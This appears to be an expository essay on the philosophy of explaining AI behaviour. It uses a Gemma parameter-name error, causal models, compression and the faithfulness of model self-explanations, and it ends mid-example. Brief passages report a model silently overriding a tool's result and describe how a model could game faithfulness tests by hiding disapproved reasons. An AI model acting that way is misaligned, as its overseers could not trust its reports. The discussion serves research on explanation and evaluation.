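# What makes a good explanation of AI behaviour: causes, the explainee's goals and counterfactual tests

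## Explanation as information about causes

To explain an AI system's behaviour is to say why the system did what it did, such as why an image classifier labelled an insect as a spider or why a chatbot got an easy question wrong. Developers want explanations so they can repair faults, auditors so they can judge whether a system is safe to use, and users so they can tell when to rely on it. Computer scientists worked on the problem in the era of expert systems and returned to it, under the name of explainable AI, once machine learning had produced systems that nobody could understand just by reading them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most of this newer work relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists had long studied the question.

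### A wrong range for a random number

Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, a 50-line animation script to explain. The script contains a small function, randomNum(max, min), which returns Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min. Gemma usually gives the output of randomNum(10, 2) as a whole number from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 shifts the range to 2 through 11. The parameter called max is therefore the number of different values the function can return, rather than the largest value.

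Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found this error with CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour and investigates it by editing prompts. On the original script, 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. The pipeline then renamed the parameters a and b, left the arithmetic and every call to the function alone, and drew 30 fresh responses. Only one had the error. Other names fitted the pattern: upper and lower brought the mistake on, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. The resulting explanation is that Gemma leans too heavily on parameter names that suggest a range. (A response also counted as free of the error if it gave no range at all. So the second figure shows that the mistake nearly vanished, without showing that the other 29 responses got the arithmetic right.)

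The *explanandum* is the fact or behaviour to be explained, in this case that Gemma misstates the range in most of its responses. The *target model* is the model whose behaviour is being explained, here Gemma. Miller calls the party that gives an explanation the *explainer* and the person who receives it the *explainee*, though a language model can fill either role. In the randomNum case, the explainer was another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which chose the edits and wrote up the result. Gemma could also have been the explainer, since anyone can ask the target model for an explanation in a follow-up message.

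An explanation can convince people without being right. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the behaviour, and *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader. Changing the parameter names made an enormous difference to Gemma's error, so poor arithmetic with rounding can't be the whole explanation, though many readers would have found it plausible. The explanation based on names is also plausible, and an experiment supports it. Karvonen and colleagues often find the written explanations from their pipeline compelling, but expect many to be partly wrong or to miss something important. They don't treat these explanations as ground truth, and they take their evaluation labels only from the measured effects of the edits.

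The question of why Gemma makes this mistake is also ambiguous. It may be about behaviour, meaning which features of the input the answer depends on. Renaming the parameters helps answer this. It may instead be about the internal computation, meaning how the network's intermediate numbers represent the names and carry them through to the answer. Or it may be about training. A natural guess is that Gemma learned from a great deal of code in which max and min really were the bounds, but editing a prompt can't test that guess. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour.

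Two other cases, which they retell from earlier work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, show why the distinction matters. One model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. Another model received a wrong result from a calculator tool but reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The cause in that case was the model's internal computation. It had already worked out the answer while processing the problem, and it reported that answer instead of the tool's.

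Medicine has the same split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. The trial result is still a useful claim about a cause.

### Explanation by general laws

For a good part of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation gave causes no independent role. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain something is to derive it from general laws. On their account, an explanation has two parts, the *explanandum* and the *explanans*, the set of statements that explains it. The explanans contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ.

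Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand with heat, and how slowly glass conducts it. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, so the column falls. They also imply that when the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did, so the column rises.

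Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must actually need them.
- The explanans must be open to test by experiment or observation.
- The statements in the explanans must be true.

On the last point, they considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans, but rejected this weaker demand. Under it, an explanation would be correct until new evidence overthrew it and incorrect afterwards. They preferred to say that it had never been correct, though people had had good reason to think it was. The same holds for explanations of AI systems. New evidence changes what we should believe about an explanation's faithfulness, but not how faithful it is.

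This *covering-law model* gives explanation and prediction the same logical form. The derivation explains an event if we already know that it happened, and predicts it if we make the derivation beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed falls short of that standard, since many cars with blown tyres stay upright. On this model, the particular conditions "cause" the event only in the sense that laws connect conditions of that kind with events of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and other early defenders of the model thought causation was too poorly understood to serve as a starting point, and wanted to account for it in terms of observable regularities.

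Two small examples did the most to undermine this account. In the first, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so s = h / tan θ, and deriving the shadow's length this way seems to explain it. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, as h = s tan θ. This derivation uses the same law and meets the same four conditions, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

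In the second example, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones takes birth control pills regularly. No man who takes birth control pills regularly gets pregnant. It follows that Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true, the argument is valid, and the generalisation arguably qualifies as a law, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones does not get pregnant.

Both faults have counterparts in work on language models. Someone who knows the measured rates and sees Gemma give a range of 2 to 9 can reasonably infer that the parameters probably had range-like names. But Gemma's wrong answer doesn't explain why the programmer chose those names, just as the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. If every script in the test set happened to carry a copyright notice, it would also be true that "Gemma usually errs on scripts with a copyright notice and parameters called max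 and min". One could derive a prediction from this generalisation, but the notice would be as irrelevant to the errors as Jones's pills are to his not getting pregnant.

The obvious diagnosis is that explaining an outcome requires citing its causes, which the backward flagpole derivation and the argument about Jones fail to do. Defenders of the covering-law model did not find this very illuminating, because it takes for granted the notion of causation they had hoped to analyse. Some later philosophers kept the idea that an explanation shows that the outcome was to be expected, and looked for a further requirement to add. The counterexamples show that derivation from laws is not enough to explain an outcome, but they leave room to argue that it is one part of an explanation.

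Salmon first tried to supply the missing ingredient with statistics. He proposed that a factor belongs in an explanation only if it changes the probability of the outcome. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills don't belong in the explanation of Jones's case. The proposal also suits systems that behave partly at random, because it drops Hempel's requirement that statistical laws make the outcome highly probable. Under that requirement, the single error that survived the renaming in Gemma's case would have no explanation. But different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. If B is a common cause of A and C, the pattern of dependence among the three can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Telling such arrangements apart requires something other than a record of which factors occur together.

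### Causal histories and what-if questions

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history. His example is a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had causes too, going back through the driver's reckless upbringing and the building of the road to the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. One person says that the tyre was *the* cause, another blames the drink, and a third the upbringing. Lewis thinks they disagree about which part of the history stands out for the purpose at hand, not about what happened.

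Information about a causal history can be negative and need not name a cause. Someone who learns that the CIA man was present by pure coincidence when His Excellency dropped dead has learned that no recent plot was part of the history. The information can also be very slight. The doctor in the old joke who explains that opium induces sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" has at least ruled out the possibility that opium is inert and that merchants sneak in afterwards to give the patient a real sedative. By the same reasoning, if someone deleted the animation code around randomNum and found the error rate unchanged, that result would help explain Gemma's mistake, though only modestly.

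Lewis thought that all explanation of events is causal, and he considered cases that seem not to fit. In one, a star stops collapsing because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics. The star had no further state to enter, and nothing pushed back against the collapse. Lewis replies that this explanation is still information about causes, though negative, because we learn from it that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. Not everyone accepts this kind of reply, and philosophers have since written a good deal about explanations that seem not to be causal. The dispute matters less for a particular output of a language model, which certainly has causes.

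Lewis also lists ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false, or true but too limited. The explainer may have had no good reason to believe it. The explainee may already know it, may want to hear about a different part of the history, may be unable to take it in, or may keep an earlier misconception after hearing it. A convincing manner matters only insofar as the explainee has to believe the information to gain from it. Lewis rejects the idea that an explanation is better for showing that the event was probable, or that familiar and simple processes produced it. If those things are true and the explainee cares about them, a good explanation will include them. If they are false, including them has no merit at all, so in the terms above, plausibility does not improve an unfaithful explanation.

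Lewis's thesis specifies what explanations are about but gives little guidance on how to check one. The philosopher James Woodward (1997) brought explanation closer to experiment. On his account, a good explanation shows both that the explanandum was to be expected in the conditions that held and how it would have changed if those conditions had been different. Woodward calls questions about such changes "what if things had been different" questions.

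The electric field around a long straight wire with evenly spread charge has strength E = λ / (2πε₀r) at distance r, where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation of this formula from Coulomb's law explains the field because it shows how the field would differ if conditions changed. The field would double if λ doubled, and halve if the distance doubled. If the wire were bent into a loop, the same law could be applied to the new geometry to find the field. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field.

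Woodward's account handles the old counterexamples. Jones would not get pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills, so citing them does not tell us how the outcome could have been different. Raising the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow some other way, such as by regrading the ground, does not change the pole's height. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted explanations that could have predicted what happened. Woodward wants explanations that also predict what would happen under changes that perhaps nobody will ever make.

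For Hitchcock and Woodward, however, the changes must be idealised *interventions*, which affect the outcome only through the thing they are meant to change. Controlled experiments are designed to approximate these. Renaming max and min comes close, because the program still does exactly what it did before. If the same edit had also removed half the script, the shorter prompt could have caused the drop from 26 errors to 1, and the experiment would have shown much less about the effect of names.

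What-if answers also have limits. Hooke's law gives the force in a spring for moderate extensions but fails if someone stretches the spring until it breaks. Woodward calls a causal generalisation's ability to hold under a range of interventions *invariance*, which comes in degrees. The claim about Gemma held when the investigator switched to upper and lower, or to multiplier and offset, so it covers more than one pair of words. The investigator can't tell from these edits whether it would also hold for a function that computes dates or for a script in another programming language.

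### Causal models and the but-for test

Computer scientists and statisticians have given these ideas a precise form. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables together with a function for each that says how its value depends on the others. In the version that Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use, the model has four components:

- exogenous variables **U**, whose values come from outside the model;
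- endogenous variables **V**, whose values the model determines;
- a function f_X for each endogenous variable X, which gives the value of X from the values of the other variables;
- a probability distribution P(**U**) over the exogenous variables.

Their running example is a holiday tan. Alice comes back from Rome with a tan, and Bob asks why. Let A stand for Alice's having been in Rome, B for sunny weather there, C for a visit to a tanning salon and E for the tan. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. Outside factors fix A, B and C, and the function for the tan is

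E = (A and B) or C.

We can now define an intervention exactly: setting X to the value x means replacing the function f_X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. For example, replacing f_C with the constant 0 represents keeping Alice out of the salon without changing Rome or its weather. This also explains why the flagpole case is asymmetric in such a model. The pole's height is an input to the shadow's function, so replacing that function can change the shadow but not the height.

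A very small model of this sort can represent Gemma's mistake. Let N be 1 if the parameter names suggest a range and 0 if they are neutral, and let E be 1 if the response misstates the range. Gemma picks its words partly at random, which is why 30 responses to the same prompt differ, so E = f_E(N, U), where the exogenous variable U stands for the random draws. E is 1 in about 87 per cent of draws when N is set to 1, and in about 3 per cent when N is set to 0.

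Those are facts about rates, but an explanation often concerns a single occasion, such as one response that misled one programmer. This calls for the notion of an *actual cause*, an event that contributed to a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The simplest criterion is the *but-for test*, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. This is the basic idea of counterfactual theories of causation, of which Lewis's 1973 theory is the best known, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Assuming there was no salon, Alice would not have tanned if she had not been in Rome, so her being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan.

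Strictly, applying the but-for test to one of Gemma's 26 wrong answers requires repeating the same random draws with neutral names, but the experiment used fresh draws each time. The error rates still put a bound on the result. If we treat them as exact and imagine the same 30 draws under both sets of names, neutral names produce the error only once. At most one of the 26 wrong answers would then have stayed wrong, so the names were a but-for cause of at least 25. An edit with a weaker effect would support a much weaker conclusion. If the number of errors had fallen only from 26 to 20, the names might have made the difference in as few as 6 of the 26 cases.

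The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose that Alice went to Rome, the sun shone, and she also visited the tanning salon, so that A, B and C are all 1. She would still have tanned without the salon, because of the Roman sun, and without the trip or the sunshine, because of the salon. None of the three events passes the test, so by that test nothing in the model caused her tan.

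The usual fix is to run the test in a situation slightly different from the actual one. If we hold A at 0, so that Alice never went to Rome, then without the salon she would now be pale, so the salon counts as a cause. If we hold C at 0 instead, both Rome and the sunshine count as causes. The best-known definition of this type comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Miller summarises it informally as three conditions: the cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred under some other values of the variables in the cause, and the cause contains nothing irrelevant. When testing the second condition, we may hold other variables at values they did not actually have.

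Miller gives a harder case, in which he presses the remote for a car whose door his wife has already unlocked with the key. The remote would have unlocked the door if she had not used the key, so her turning the key fails the but-for test, even though it clearly unlocked the door. A good analysis should count the key as a cause but not the remote, whereas in Alice's case it should count both routes to the tan. Competing definitions handle such cases slightly differently. Harding and colleagues do not choose between them and assume only that, in cases of overdetermination, every contributing event is an actual cause.

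Overdetermination matters in practice to anyone who explains a language model's behaviour by editing its prompts. Suppose the animation script had also contained a comment stating, wrongly, that the results run from 2 to 9. The error might then remain after renaming the parameters, because of the comment, or after deleting the comment, because of the names. Someone who tried only one edit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the names nor the comment mattered, when each was enough to produce the mistake. They would need to make both edits together to discover this.

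Counting every contributing event as a cause gives the right verdict about Alice, but it makes the list of causes very long. Gemma's wrong answer was caused by the parameter names, the programmer's choice to call a multiplier "max", the user's wish to have the script explained, whatever in the training data gave Gemma the habit, and the electricity supply to the data centre. Each of these supports a true answer to some what-if question. Harding and colleagues observe that the interventionist account doesn't specify which of those questions matter most, or what an explainer should provide so that someone else can answer them. Miller notes that people nonetheless pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. The parameter names are useful to a programmer who wants a correct description of the script, because the programmer can rename the two parameters. Gemma's developers can't rename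 every user's parameters, so they would rather hear about the training data. The causal model is the same for both, and it doesn't determine which causes to mention to whom.

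## Compactness: what an explanation can leave out

Someone could write down every cause of a neural network's output that lies inside the network. Gemma-3-27B has about 27 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, and uses most of them in arithmetic each time it produces a word or part of a word. A log of all that arithmetic for one wrong answer about randomNum would end in exactly the words Gemma wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a log the "straightforward explanation" of an output. It is causal, accurate and testable, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. They still judge it a poor explanation because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. A programmer could read the whole log without learning that renaming two parameters would remove the error.

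Some philosophers deny that extra detail does any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elliott Sober's view that the worst one can say of a very detailed explanation is that it "explains too much". He thinks the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. His view is plausible when the detail accompanies a general claim, since it only takes more of the reader's time. It is much less plausible when the detail replaces the general claim. For example, any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most of them.

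### Removing what made no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, proposes a rule for what to drop. An explanation should keep the causal factors that made a difference to whether the phenomenon occurred, and leave out those that affected only how it occurred. He calls this the *kairetic* account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. For a window that a rock has broken, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

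1. Write down true premises about the causes that together imply that the window breaks. The derivation has to follow the direction of the causal process, which rules out deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow.
2. Strike out any premise that the others can do without. The rock's colour goes, and so does the thrower's name.
3. Replace each remaining premise with the weakest version that still does the job. The rock's exact mass and speed become a momentum above some threshold.
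4. Stop when any further cut would break the implication.

Which details can be left out depends on what is being explained. If the question is why the crack ran to the upper left corner, the explanation has to include the exact point of impact. When an outcome is partly random, Strevens requires only that the premises make it highly probable. An explanation of Gemma's error has to keep the premise that the parameter names suggest a range, because the error nearly vanished when they didn't. It can omit the fact that one of the names was "max" rather than "upper".

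Strevens even allows an explanation to include false claims about factors that made no difference. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules do collide, but the law would hold either way, and he thinks the false assumption helps show the reader that collisions don't matter.

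The third step has a loophole, because the weakest premise that implies a broken window is something like "a rock hit it, or a sonic boom did, or…", which nobody wants as an explanation. Strevens therefore also requires *cohesion*, meaning that the different ways a premise could be true must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Critics have found this requirement the hardest to accept. Biologists use one pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. By Strevens's standard, those equations don't explain very deeply on their own, since the underlying processes differ so much. He says that scientists set such differences aside as part of a "framework" that they take for granted. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, replies that frameworks improve explanations.

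A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens wants the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy but gives no way to measure them or to trade one against another. The reviewers add that a rival account of explanation, such as Woodward's, might be much more general than Strevens's and only slightly less accurate. In that case, the rival would be better by Strevens's own standard.

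Stephen Yablo, another philosopher, offers a test for single causes that needs no physics. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his best-known example, in which a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. Naming the target's scarlet colour as the cause is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red, and naming the fact that it was coloured is too general, since she would have ignored a green target.

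Yablo states the test precisely in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred with the first present and the second absent. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. A cause must screen off every more specific version of itself, and no less specific version may screen it off. Red passes, but scarlet fails because red screens it off, and "coloured" fails because it doesn't screen off red. For Gemma, "the parameter was called max" is too specific, like scarlet, and "the parameter had a name" is too general. "The names suggested a range" is about right, judging by the names the investigator tried.

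Yablo also holds that saying scarlet caused the peck is false, not just unhelpful. An explainer doesn't need to settle whether he is right, because "red" is the better explanation either way.

### How general to be

Hitchcock and Woodward call one explanation deeper than another if it answers more what-if questions about the same outcome. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation also lets us work out how that speed would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body were much further away, so Newton's law explains the fall more deeply. For AI systems, this standard affects which variables an explanation should use and how accurate and broad it should be.

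An image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. We could explain the mistake by listing the yellow pixels or by saying that yellow dominated the picture. The second explanation, if correct, covers many other photographs, while the list covers little beyond this one. More abstract variables therefore usually let us answer more questions, but they can be too abstract. "Sophie the pigeon pecked because something stimulated her" would cover every peck she ever makes if "stimulated" meant seeing red, seeing food or feeling a tickle on the chin, but food and tickles had nothing to do with this peck. It is sensible to use the most abstract variable that brings in nothing irrelevant to the case.

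Accuracy can require a more specific variable. If only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, then "high cholesterol causes heart disease" gives wrong answers about patients whose cholesterol is mostly high-density. Citing low-density cholesterol instead is better because it gives correct answers about what would happen if a patient's cholesterol levels were different.

Scope, the number of systems that an explanation applies to, is more contentious. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it adds depth in itself. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law covers both falling bodies and gases, but explains no more about the pressure of a gas than Boyle's law does alone. A wider explanation of an AI system, however, can reveal more about the original case. One classifier recognised the tench, a fish, by the fingers around it, because the training photographs mostly showed anglers holding up their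 catch. The general claim that networks pick up irrelevant features that accompany a label applies to many models. It also lets us predict how this classifier would change if its developers retrained it on photographs of tench without hands. Since this answers a new what-if question about the original case, even Hitchcock and Woodward could count it towards depth.

### Counting the bits

Unlike these accounts, *description length* provides a way to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter explanation. It is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to write down an explanation together with corrections for its errors.

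Suppose, using invented numbers, an investigator makes 100 variants of the animation prompt and notes for each whether Gemma usually misstates the range. Listing the results takes one bit per variant, or 100 bits. A rule such as "Gemma errs when the names suggest a range" might take 20 bits and be right about 97 variants. To correct it, the investigator first gives the number of exceptions, which lies between 0 and 100 and so takes log₂ 101, or about 7 bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 variants out of 100, so identifying the exceptions takes about 17 more bits. The total is about 44 bits.

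Suppose a longer rule, with extra clauses about comments and script length, gets all 100 variants right. It takes 60 bits, or 67 if the investigator also has to state that there are no exceptions. The imperfect rule is still more compact, because the longer one uses 40 extra bits to avoid corrections that take only 24. With seven exceptions instead of three, the short rule and its corrections would take about 61 bits and would no longer be clearly shorter. If Gemma's errors followed no pattern, we should not expect any rule, with its corrections, to be shorter than the plain list.

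In practice, an explainer would state the short rule and leave out the exceptions, which makes the compression *lossy*. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that this conflicts with proportionality, which favours the variable that carries the most information about the effect. People say that smoking causes lung cancer, although a claim about the number of cigarettes, their tar content and the years of smoking would be more informative. In *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation*, Kinney and Lombrozo ran three studies with 1,391 participants and found that people preferred more compressed causal models and tolerated some loss of information. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) proposes that the acceptable loss depends on what the information is worth to a particular agent in a particular situation.

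Compression alone doesn't make an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), notes that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

The bit counts also depend on the language. The 20-bit rule is that short only if the language has a short expression for "suggests a range". In a language that could only spell out names, the rule would become a list (max, upper, limit and so on) and might well take more than 60 bits. Someone could also cheat by coining the word "gemmish" for exactly those variants on which Gemma errs. "Gemma errs on gemmish prompts" is very short and has no exceptions, but only because the definition of "gemmish" contains the whole list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define description length relative to a background theory.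 A theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest description differs by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the data. But that amount can easily exceed the 16 bits that separate our two rules. For a difference this small, the investigator has to fix the language beforehand and count the bits in any new definitions.

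### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

Kinney and Lombrozo's participants preferred simple explanations, but their choices can't show that this preference leads to the truth. It may only reflect the reader's taste and have no bearing on what the model did.

A counting argument shows why a good fit by a short rule is evidence of a real regularity. There are only about two million rules of 20 bits or fewer. If coin flips had decided which of the 100 variants Gemma got wrong, the chance that even one of those rules would be right about 97 or more is less than one in a billion billion. Long rules can easily fit by chance. With 50 variants instead of 100, there would be about two thousand rules of up to 60 bits for every possible pattern of errors, so an explainer could expect to find a perfect fit whatever the model had done. The argument doesn't assume a preference for short rules, but it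 does require choosing the language before seeing the results, which is why "gemmish" proves nothing.

The argument shows only that Gemma's errors follow the names in prompts like those tested. An intervention is needed to tell whether the names cause the errors or merely accompany the cause. The argument also doesn't show that the computation inside the network is simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, and a faithful account of such a model's internals would be long.

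### Explanatory virtues and compact proofs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nonetheless make a stronger claim for simplicity, listing it among the *explanatory virtues*, properties they take to be reliable indicators of truth. They write about *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain neural networks by finding the internal steps that produce their behaviour. The field needs a way to choose between explanations, since two teams have published incompatible mechanisms for the same model.

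Their framework first asks whether an explanation is valid. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. The virtues then rank the valid explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take them from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel and Oppenheim's work on laws. The virtues include accuracy on the data at hand, accounting for many observations together, and appeal to general principles. Three matter most for choosing between explanations:

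- *Simplicity* can mean the number of entities that an explanation mentions, its description length, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting entities is the weakest of these measures, because a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one.
- *Fruitfulness* is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would improve log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data.

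With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, that last expression is the negative of the total description length. The 60-bit rule above is therefore easy to vary, because cutting its extra clauses reduces the total to 44 bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how far they take the virtues into account. *Clustering* sorts inputs or internal states into groups and treats the model's behaviour on a typical member as representative of the rest. It makes testable predictions, and changing the number of groups makes it simpler or more detailed, but it doesn't identify causal steps.

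A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders value accuracy and simplicity, but the explanations can still be too easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the model's output and researchers tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of active features gives them a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

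In *circuit analysis*, researchers look for a part of the network that carries out one task and match it to a simple causal model, so that interventions on the model correspond to interventions on the network. The resulting explanations do well on accuracy and testability but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain.

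*Compact proofs*, a method Gross and colleagues published in 2024, come out best. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy on some task is at least a certain figure. They want that figure to be close to the true accuracy and the proof to take little computation to check. Running the model on every possible input gives a perfect guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation, and corresponds to the log of all the arithmetic. An explanation that captures the mechanism lets a much shorter proof cover many inputs together. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee weakens by an amount researchers can measure. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

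The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements on a three-level scale, and Jaburi also works on compact proofs. The ratings cover what each method aims for, not how often its explanations are right.

### Short and long self-explanations

People who use a language model can ask it for a short or long *self-explanation*, its own account of why it behaved as it did. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied how the length of these explanations affects their measured faithfulness in 75 models from 13 families. They used three sets of questions about common sense and about whether one sentence follows from another. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, keeping only the most natural-sounding 5 per cent of insertions. They then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the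 inserted word.

In one case, the text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, gave a 99.8 per cent probability that the text left this open. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave a 93.8 per cent probability that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish", the word that had changed its answer.

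An earlier measure, the Counterfactual Test, takes the insertions that changed the answer and counts how often the explanation mentions them. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead use the *phi-CCT*, the correlation between a word's changing the answer and the explanation's mentioning it. Let p be the share of insertions that change the answer, m the share of those that the explanations mention, f the share of the other insertions that they mention, and q the share mentioned overall. Then

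phi-CCT = (m − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

Repeating every question no longer helps, because it makes m and f equal. But the score also depends on p, which has more to do with the choice of test words than with the honesty of the explanations. Invented figures for two styles of explanation show how much this matters:

| Style | Mentions words that changed the answer (m) | Mentions other words (f) | phi-CCT if 2% of words change the answer | phi-CCT if 50% do |
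|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensive | 90% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Inserting random words rarely changes an answer. On one of the question sets, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer. When changes are this rare, mentioning an irrelevant word lowers the correlation much more than omitting a relevant one. Qwen scored higher when the prompt asked for concise explanations, but that doesn't show that short explanations are more faithful.

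To get round this, Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure, F-AUROC. They ask each model for explanations under five length settings, which range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and include one with no length instruction, and plot m against f for each. The area under the outline of these points is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The measure doesn't depend on p, and a model scores higher if it can be brief or thorough as the user requires. Within each family, larger models scored higher. Every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the questions themselves, and F-AUROC correlated with accuracy most strongly.

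Siegel and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this trend. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones that people would find plausible anyway, so there is little to conceal. They also prove that if a model's mentions are unrelated to what changed its answers, its expected score is at most 0 on the phi-CCT and 0.5 on F-AUROC. A model therefore can't score well by simply repeating the question, but it could still exploit the test in subtler ways. It could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are what the test inserts, or to list important words without saying how they affected its answer. It could also learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons, which a test built on harmless adjectives would be unlikely to detect.

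## Filling a gap in what the explainee knows

The rule "Gemma errs when the names suggest a range" has the same length in bits for every reader, but an engineer who has already seen the effect learns nothing from it. Around 1960, the philosopher Michael Scriven, an early critic of the covering-law model, held that the right explanation is the one that fills a particular gap in someone's understanding. In one of his examples, a person's knee catches the edge of a table, an ink bottle tips over and the ink ruins the carpet. Someone who asks what happened to the carpet needs to hear about the knee, but not about a law on the stability of bottles, because they already know what happens when somebody jolts a table.

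### Making a fact less surprising

Scriven's view leaves unclear what a gap is. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people ask for explanations of facts that surprise them, and that an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising.

There is a snag, which is that someone who asks why Alice is tanned already knows that she is. They give her tan a probability of 1, and no information can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore works with two states of belief. One is what the person believes now, with probabilities P. The other is as close to it as possible except that the person is not yet sure of the fact, with probabilities P⁻. Halpern and Pearl (2014), in *Causes and Explanations*, summarise his definition as three conditions for X to explain a fact E:

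- P(E) = 1, so the person is certain of E.
- 0 < P(X) < 1, so the person is unsure about X.
- P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E), so learning X would have made E more likely.

The increase in the last condition is the *explanatory power* of X, and it can be small. In Scriven's example, only people who have had syphilis for a long time develop paresis, and only a few of them do. Learning that a patient had syphilis makes the paresis somewhat less surprising, which meets Gärdenfors's condition. But Hempel and Oppenheim wanted an explanation to be able to predict the event, and knowing about the syphilis is far from enough to predict paresis.

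The story of Alice's tan is Harding and colleagues' version of an example from Gärdenfors. Bob can see the tan and knows the function behind it, E = (A and B) or C. Five situations fit what he knows:

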